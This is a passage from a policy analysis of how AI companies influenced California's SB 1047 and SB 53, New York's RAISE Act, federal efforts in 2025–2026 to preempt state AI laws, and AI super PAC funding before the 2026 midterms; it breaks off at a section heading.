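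Wiener amended the bill in August. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) reports that he said "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed" by Anthropic, though not all of them. This is unusually good evidence of influence, since legislators seldom name the company whose draft they used. He did not say which amendments he meant, so linking Anthropic to any particular change requires comparing the texts.

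Anthropic had asked Wiener to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, and he did. Calvin, an adviser to the bill's co-sponsor, attributed the change to stakeholders' worries about excessive overhead in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the discretion the division would have, and Wiener had already told start-up founders that he was open to dropping it. Anthropic helped bring about the change, but we can't tell whether Wiener would have made it without Anthropic's request.

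The rule on fine-tuning (training an existing model further) is clearer evidence of Anthropic's influence. The June version covered anyone who fine-tuned a large model with 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. Anthropic proposed a threshold of $10 million or a tenth of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used $10 million. Andreessen Horowitz had also objected to the lack of a cost threshold, but it did not propose this figure in its letter.

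The amendments also removed the perjury penalty and a rule on uniform pricing, and limited most fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Anthropic had asked for all three changes. Crouse reported that the amendments had also ended the attorney general's power to sue over breaches, but the final text kept that power. Anthropic did not get a longer deadline for reporting incidents, and cloud companies still had to check the identity of large customers. The final bill moved the start of yearly outside audits from 2028 in the June version to 2026.

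Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* described the resulting bill as weaker. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain.

### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model for something risky or something trivial. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and said a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

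Newsom's reasons differed somewhat from the companies'. OpenAI had wanted frontier safety left to the federal government, which Newsom refused to accept. Andreessen Horowitz had said the bill's threshold would cover too many small companies, while Newsom thought it left out too many small models. But he shared the industry's worry about slowing innovation. Several members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, had also urged him to veto the bill.

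Newsom later signed SB 53, which makes his stated reason for the veto harder to accept as a full explanation. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 applies only to models trained with a great deal of computing, and it puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue. The difference was that it placed a lighter burden on those companies. That is consistent with Newsom giving way to industry, but also with his wanting to begin cautiously and gather evidence. The veto gave the bill's opponents the result they wanted, but the public record does not show how much their pressure contributed.

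### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* quoted her fear that the bill might protect "Big Tech", and noted that the Stanford institute she co-directed was partly funded by companies such as Google and IBM. This is the kind of indirect route to policymakers that Wei and colleagues describe, although Li saw her argument as going against the interests of large companies.

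The group's June 2025 report favoured public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports and outside assessment of risks. Wiener then expanded SB 53, which until then had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing centre. His office presented the new version as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field.

The summer draft included independent audits, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection delayed until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, but the final bill left them out. Anthropic had criticised the audit rules in SB 1047 as ambiguous, and Andreessen Horowitz had objected to the lack of agreed standards. One can reasonably infer that similar objections mattered in 2025, but neither company's letter proves it.

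SB 53 matches another of Anthropic's requests more exactly. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people trying to deal with it. Wiener refused then, but SB 53 allows 15 days. It is only an inference that the request led to this change, since Wiener's staff could have taken the number from the European Union's AI Act, which also uses 15 days as the outer limit for reporting most serious incidents.

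OpenAI's main request in 2025 was for a single set of obligations. In August it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The final law adopts a small part of this request by allowing state officials to designate a federal incident-reporting standard that developers can follow instead of California's. OpenAI welcomed this as a path towards harmonisation with federal rules. Its public request came before the law was final and may have influenced the clause, but Wiener has not publicly credited the company with it.

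The California Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Anthropic had endorsed the bill shortly before, saying that it preferred national rules but that powerful AI would be developed whether or not Washington had acted. It praised the bill for requiring disclosure where SB 1047 had prescribed technical measures. Meta called the new law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that parts of it took account of start-ups, but objected to any state regulation of how companies develop AI.

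SB 53 has much smaller penalties than SB 1047 would have had. If a company had spent $1 billion on computing for a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it counts as large. SB 53 also sets no limit on acceptable risk. Each company sets its own limit in its framework, and the attorney general can sue if the company does not follow that framework.

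This arrangement, in which companies write their own obligations, soon led to a dispute over wording. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the following month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had left out safeguards that its framework required for such a model. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the framework was ambiguous on the point.

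California returned to outside checks later in 2026 with SB 813, a separate act on independent verification organisations. The Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future later targeted when he ran for Congress, wrote the RAISE Act to be narrower than SB 1047. An early draft required yearly outside audits, but they dropped that requirement before the legislature voted. The version that passed in June 2025 still barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

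Andreessen Horowitz's Anjney Midha called the bill stupid and said it would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Anthropic did not endorse it either. Its co-founder Jack Clark said publicly that the bill was too broad and that fines of millions of dollars for minor breaches could endanger smaller companies. Gounardes replied that Clark's criticism was wrong because he had written the bill so that it would not apply to smaller companies.

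Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill. In December she proposed replacing most of its text with language from SB 53. The sponsors accepted much of this but kept the 72-hour deadline and secured a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The agreement dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The legislature passed the agreed changes in early 2026.

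Hochul said that building on California's law would give the two states a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. The largest developers had also been asking for uniform rules, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the outcome. A governor could want two big states to have matching laws without being lobbied, so the similarity to SB 53 does not by itself show that she acted for the companies. But consistency alone doesn't explain why the common standard had to be the weaker of the two. She also didn't match California on everything, which suggests that the sponsors had some bargaining power.

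The amended act takes effect in January 2027. By December 2026, federal officials were trying to override state AI laws altogether.

### Do the laws protect Anthropic from smaller rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Others in the industry had for years made similar accusations against companies that warned of catastrophe.

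The charge has a serious argument behind it, which is that fixed costs weigh more on small companies, as Peltzman's example of drug testing showed. Andreessen Horowitz made the same point about SB 1047, saying that large companies have many lawyers while start-ups would have to hire expensive ones from outside. Anthropic told Newsom that the burden was feasible "for companies like ours". KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said SB 53's testing and disclosure rules described something Anthropic already did. Whatever its motives, a company gains an advantage from a rule that adds almost nothing to its own costs but raises its competitors'.

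Start-ups could also suffer even if the law did not regulate them. Many build their products on models they can download for free. If liability led Meta to stop releasing such models, the start-ups would have to buy access from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Exempting small companies would not prevent this. More than 130 founders signed a letter opposing SB 1047, organised by the start-up investor Y Combinator. The head of Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, also opposed the bill.

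Their fears had some basis in the first version of SB 1047, which covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, because a small company might have been able to build one cheaply as methods improved. The $100 million threshold removed that problem. It also weakens Andreessen Horowitz's claim that progress in computing would soon bring many start-ups under the bill. If the price of computing halves, a training run that cost $100 million would cost $50 million, and its developer would no longer be covered. The firm said that many AI start-ups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to train models, but a company can raise that much without spending it all on computing for one model.

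SB 53 has no such cost threshold, so it covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing used for training grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, a company whose largest model used 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about 20 months. If its revenue were below $500 million, though, it would have few duties and would not need a full safety framework. It would have to report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It would also have to publish what Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes as a transparency report, with basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions.

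Suppose the full set of duties costs any large company $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and 0.1% for one with $5 billion. The law therefore puts companies just over the revenue threshold at a disadvantage against the biggest. But it exempts a start-up with billions from investors and little revenue from most of the duties that Google, Meta and OpenAI face, so it is a poor way to keep out newcomers. None of the three bills requires a licence, which Stigler expected an industry to want.

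The concern about downloadable models also applies less to SB 53, which creates no new liability for what other people do with a model. Meta, which had emphasized that concern in 2024, did not repeat its opposition.

Amodei answered Sacks the same month. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption to protect start-ups, and that harming them would make no sense when tens of thousands of them were its customers. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a company can sell to small firms and still want to keep others from training competing models. Anthropic's lobbying record is better evidence, since a company trying to raise barriers to entry would have little reason to take the positions it took. In 2024 it asked California to abolish the proposed regulator, shorten the list of duties and raise the threshold for fine-tuning, and in 2025 its co-founder criticised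 New York's bill on behalf of small companies.

Wei and colleagues had already named Andreessen Horowitz among the companies whose warnings about regulatory capture seemed self-serving. Most of the experts they interviewed in early 2024 did not think American AI policy had been captured, but most feared that industry would eventually get rules that were too weak, or none. The history of these bills fits that fear better than it fits Sacks's charge. Both states dropped requirements for outside audits and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

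SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's liability clause. Dickinson and other critics who distrust laws written for a single technology would rather rely on general tort law. By that standard, the omission is a particular loss, because Anthropic had described its version of SB 1047 as mostly a clarification of tort law.

Anyone alleging corrosive capture would still have to show that the stronger rules would have served the public better. Many AI researchers, and Anthropic, thought that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. If they were right, a detailed mandate could have done harm. That argument is less persuasive against outside audits, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its plan without knowing which plan is best. The governor's advisers had also favoured some outside assessment.

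## The attempts in Washington to override state AI laws

Leading the Future and most of the large developers want one national rulebook in place of state AI laws. Preemption would give them that, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Republicans in Congress, President Trump and later some Democrats made the eight attempts below. None had produced a statute by the end of November 2026, although the proposed terms had changed a great deal.

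| Attempt | State laws at risk | Federal duties for developers in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | Nearly all laws written for AI, for ten years | None | Senate removed it |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Most laws written for AI, with exceptions in dispute | None agreed | Republican leaders dropped it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers "onerous" | None | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
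| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome" standard | Few, according to critics | Recommendations only |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on the development of models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | Sponsors replaced it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties that grow with the developer's size, plus emergency orders | Introduced |
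| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, scope not public | A duty of care and a federal power to block releases | Not law |
| House plan, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Those of the FRONTIER Act | Left to the next Congress |

### The argument over differing state rules

Companies object that fifty states could write fifty sets of rules for the same product. Suppose one state's law costs a developer $2 million a year. If 20 states copy that law exactly, the cost barely rises, because the same safety plan and reports will satisfy all of them. If each of the 20 requires a different document on a different schedule, the cost could approach $40 million without making anyone safer. A large state like California can also in effect set the rules for the other states, since few developers would train a separate model for it.

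OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes partly bypassing Congress through what the company calls reverse federalism, in which states would pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), who sponsored the main House bills, argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines.

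A different argument for federal rules, made in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), is that states lack the capacity to supervise these companies. Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers, but it gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Developers will pay their own auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and take away the licences of bad ones. Bullock studies catastrophic risk at the Institute for Law & AI and opposes broad preemption, so the argument has support outside the AI companies.

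The states' main reply is that Congress has failed to act. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls state legislators a backstop for technology policy (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Many state officials would welcome federal rules as long as states could keep their own. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in September 2026 to regulate AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

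State rules on frontier safety also vary less than the companies' argument suggests. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the strictest failed. The companies therefore have more to fear from future state laws on catastrophic risk than from existing ones. Their complaint is stronger on subjects such as deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, where state laws vary more.

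### Ten years without state rules

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. It spared laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary fraud law. Bullock writes that it would have put essentially nothing in place of the laws it blocked.

The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Her vote would have defeated the whole bill. Her mistake fits Culpepper's argument that business does best on issues that attract little attention.

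The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed it in the New York Times, calling it far too blunt. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also objected.

Senate rules made the clause harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes to advance. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, but everything in it must affect the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal infrastructure money. A state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money.

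With 53 seats, Republicans could lose only three of their own votes. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for artists and children. She soon decided that the exceptions were too weak and withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

That vote makes the moratorium look less popular than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove it, presumably because he had already lost and saw no point in holding out. Still, its supporters had failed to unite their own party, even on a bill that needed no Democratic votes. They were asking senators to give up their states' laws on children, fraud and fake images without offering federal protections to replace them.

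### A second attempt, and then an order

In September 2025, Cruz released a "light-touch" framework that could lead to preemption, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). The framework came with a draft bill for a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported that by November Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

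Republican leaders hoped to attach a block on state AI laws to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and few members like to oppose. Trump publicly backed the idea. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats, and Republicans were divided. Some wanted states to keep the right to protect children and prevent fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Party leaders dropped the plan in early December.

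Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any money left over from a $42 billion broadband programme once they had paid for their networks (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

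An executive order doesn't need a vote in Congress, but it can't repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. One argument is that a state law burdens commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in small crates, although nearly all the pork came from other states. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

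The order did not cause a general retreat by the states. Six months after it was issued, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI. Some legislators may still have dropped their bills or quietly weakened them to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money.

### Lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota

The campaign came closest to success in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI in important decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and on 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case. It was the first time the department had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

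The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people by race or sex, while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

No court ruled on the argument, because on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The outcome suited xAI, and the timing suggests that the lawsuit helped. But Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed its start. The suit may only have sped up changes that Colorado would have made anyway.

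On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. It says that federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law and does not bind the courts. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed its law. EPIC replied to the proposal that the FTC had no power to override state law.

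xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. In August, the Justice Department filed in support of the company while a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Several Republicans had opposed the moratorium because they wanted to protect state laws of this kind. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the task force's or the FTC's theories as something to watch for.

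### Federal rules in exchange for state ones

In a framework for legislation sent to Congress on 20 March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The same month Blackburn released her own draft, which would override some state AI laws but leave states certain consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. She had led the vote to remove the moratorium, so at least some of the 99 senators must have objected to its terms and not to preemption itself. House Democrats responded with a bill to protect the states' power to regulate.

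Obernolte had meanwhile spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the announcement persuaded her to back a federal bill.

The two published their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), on 4 June. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have kept their general laws and regulated what happened after a model's release.

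In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors. The auditors would have judged whether each developer's safeguards were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its risk of catastrophe. The draft defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Violations could have brought penalties of up to $1 million a day. The audit rules, like the preemption, would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them.

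The draft's audit rules had two weaknesses. Bullock noticed that the draft would have punished a developer for refusing an audit but not clearly for ignoring its findings. It would also have given auditors immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Auditors would therefore have had less reason to be careful, unless the federal licensing body was strict.

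The bigger dispute was over how much state law the draft would override. Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another on watermarks. Bullock expected courts to go further. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which federal law did not let states do. A state rule on how chatbots treat children applies to a finished product, but by the same reasoning a judge might treat it as a rule on development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

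Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Carson called its preemption a "generational mistake", and his group bought advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Bullock thought its safety rules were the best yet proposed in Congress, but considered the draft worse than nothing because it would stop states from responding to more dangerous models until 2029.

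OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The blueprint would have written recent state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It resembles the draft in some ways, but its publication can't explain the resemblance, because the published text of the draft carries a time stamp from the morning of 2 June. OpenAI could have influenced the draft through earlier private conversations, or both documents may have copied California. Bullock found that the draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53.

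### A narrower bill in July

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the safety rules and greatly narrowed the preemption. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explains that states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, but the summary names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the clause's targets. States could still protect minors, decide what AI their own agencies buy, and regulate companies that use AI.

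The bill sets stricter requirements for larger developers. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion also need continuous outside assessment.

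The FRONTIER Act counts a company's spending as well as its revenue, which fills a gap in California's SB 53. A company with $200 million in revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI is exempt from most of SB 53's duties but would need an audit under the FRONTIER Act. This weakens the argument that the Act favors well-funded developers.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations. In exchange, no other federal official could restrict a company's model on those grounds. In June the administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Under the bill, the government would have to justify such a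 decision at a hearing, and the developer could appeal to a court.

Several critics of the June draft changed their minds. In *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". According to another release from her office, the consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed it because the narrower preemption answered its main concern. As a sponsor's list of endorsements, *What They're Saying* leaves out opponents. But it quotes researchers and advocacy groups and no frontier developer, which shows who had gained influence over the text.

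One research group on the list objected that state laws should stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Carson's group still opposed the preemption and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

### The Senate draft and the new House

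Senators Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) began work on their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned about it in September. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not decided how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

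They had not published a text either, but Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving comments on it to congressional staff. Hall and Deardorff describe this kind of help, and it is easiest to give before anyone else has seen the draft. When a bill appears, outsiders can't tell which clauses a company suggested and which it failed to keep out. The Senate bill had not become law by the end of November.

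Democrats will control the House from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a new plan for the FRONTIER Act based on "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. The earlier drafts had set a ceiling in the areas they covered. If federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, a state could demand them within 24 under a floor but not under a ceiling.

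A floor would let states go further, so it would not give companies the single set of rules they want. It would also lead to arguments over which law is stricter. If a state allowed 15 days for a report but required much more detail, a court would have to decide whether that protected people better than a short report within 72 hours.

All the bills expire with the old Congress in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto any version he considers too strict. In the meantime, companies have to follow state law, except where a court suspends it.

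### What the companies report spending

Federal disclosure filings show rapid growth in lobbying spending by the two best-known AI start-ups. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and just over $3 million for the same years. Meta, a much older company with many other interests in Washington, reported $24.4 million for 2024 and more than $26 million for 2025. There is no full-year total for 2026 yet because fourth-quarter reports are not due until January 2027.

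The $180 million in AI political donations before the midterms is about thirty times what OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending on lobbying in 2025.

Each filing gives one sum for everything a company lobbied on. Meta's total includes work on privacy, advertising and taxes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it spent on preemption. The filings list bills but don't show whether a company supported or opposed them. Trade associations file separately, which hides much of the lobbying their members pay for. The federal totals also leave out lobbying in state capitals, where companies fought over SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

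The cost of lobbying also does not measure its influence. Altman's meetings with congressional leaders probably cost OpenAI very little, but they may have mattered more than months of work by junior lobbyists.

### Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

Even perfect figures might not predict who wins. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 policy issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002. To avoid studying only famous fights, they asked a sample of lobbyists about their most recent issue, then interviewed people on the different sides and tracked the outcomes. Policy on most of the issues had not changed after four years, but when it did change, it usually changed a lot.

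The side with more money had little advantage, and the side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. Having more allies among senior officials was a much better predictor of success. Money mattered little partly because rich and poor groups often want the same thing, so both sides have money. In the fight over the moratorium, for example, Anthropic was on the same side as Republican governors and child-safety campaigners, against some of the largest companies in the world.

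The finding does not prove that money is useless. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy reflects earlier victories by wealthy groups, which only need to defend it. Their study also began with issues that lobbyists were already working on, so it offers little evidence about problems that never reached Washington because nobody could pay to raise them.

Opponents of a new law have a large advantage in Congress because they need to block it at only one stage. Suppose a preemption bill has to pass a House committee, the full House, a Senate committee and a 60-vote test in the Senate, and then be signed by the president, with a 70% chance at each stage. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Trump was the most senior ally that supporters of preemption could have had, but he could guarantee only the signature.

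Repeated attempts reduce the advantage of defending the status quo. If supporters of a federal override tried six times with an independent 17% chance each time, the chance of at least one success would be about 67%. Real attempts are not independent, because the same opponents return each time with better arguments and longer mailing lists. But the companies need to win only once, and the federal law would then be the status quo and hard to change.

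The same advantage used to favour the companies that wanted no regulation. Before states acted, every failed bill in Congress left AI developers free of special rules. Once California and New York had passed their laws, a failed bill left those laws in place, and companies that disliked them needed Congress to override them. This gave legislators a reason to ask for more in exchange, which may help explain why the offers grew from nothing in 2025 to audits and emergency powers in 2026. The alarm over Mythos is at least as good an explanation, since it also changed the minds of people who had no stake in preemption.

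An expiry date shifts the advantage toward opponents of preemption, because supporters need another majority to extend it. If Congress had passed the June draft, supporters would have needed that majority within three years, or states could have begun enforcing their laws again. The 2025 moratorium would have given them ten years.

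## AI super PACs in the 2026 congressional elections

The 2026 elections decided who in Congress will vote on the next attempts to override state AI laws. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's spending tracker, cited in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). That is less than half of the $180 million that AI developers and a few rich individuals had given to political groups by September. The rest includes gifts for public education, money for state races and more than $20 million that Leading the Future never spent.

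### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and said it had more than $100 million to spend. Its main super PAC passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and to American Mission, which supports Republicans. It also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI. The group says its mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and to oppose politicians who support those policies.

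The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. The main super PAC's filing for that period showed $50.3 million, according to NOTUS (2026), and $50 million of it came from four people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. The rest of the announced total may be pledges or money given to the nonprofit. Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Smaller donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity.

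Many news reports call this OpenAI's super PAC, but Brockman says he gave in a personal capacity.

### Public First and the conditions on Anthropic's gifts

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. One of its leaders is Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First has one super PAC that supports Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), another that supports Republicans (Defending Our Values) and a third that can support either party. A nonprofit, Public First Action, supplies much of the super PACs' money.

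Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that both gifts are for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that neither side mentioned this condition at first, although prominent news articles had said Anthropic's money would fund the super PACs.

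The condition may have had little effect, because a gift restricted to education can free other money for elections. Suppose the nonprofit has $60 million from other donors and wants to spend $20 million on public education. Without Anthropic's gift, it has $40 million left for elections. With a $20 million gift that it may spend only on education, it can spend the whole $60 million on elections. The condition limits the nonprofit only if it would otherwise have spent less than $20 million on education. Spending more on education also raises the amount the nonprofit may spend on elections, because tax law doesn't allow elections to be its main purpose. Although Anthropic's money bought no advertisements for candidates, its gifts may have increased the number of such advertisements.

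Much less is known about the other donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on 30 June that $20 million of the $80 million had arrived in the previous ten days, and that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. About $60 million therefore came from other donors. Carson told the Associated Press that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything (Newsday, 2026). He has also mentioned donations from employees of OpenAI and Google, but he has not published a list of donors, and the law doesn't require one.

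The super PACs must name their donors, but the named donor is often a nonprofit. In the second quarter of 2026, Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit Public First Action and $3.3 million from its sister super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The sister super PAC had raised its money largely from Anthropic's executives and staff, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. About three-quarters of the money from the two groups therefore can't be traced to a person or company.

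### What the two networks disagree about

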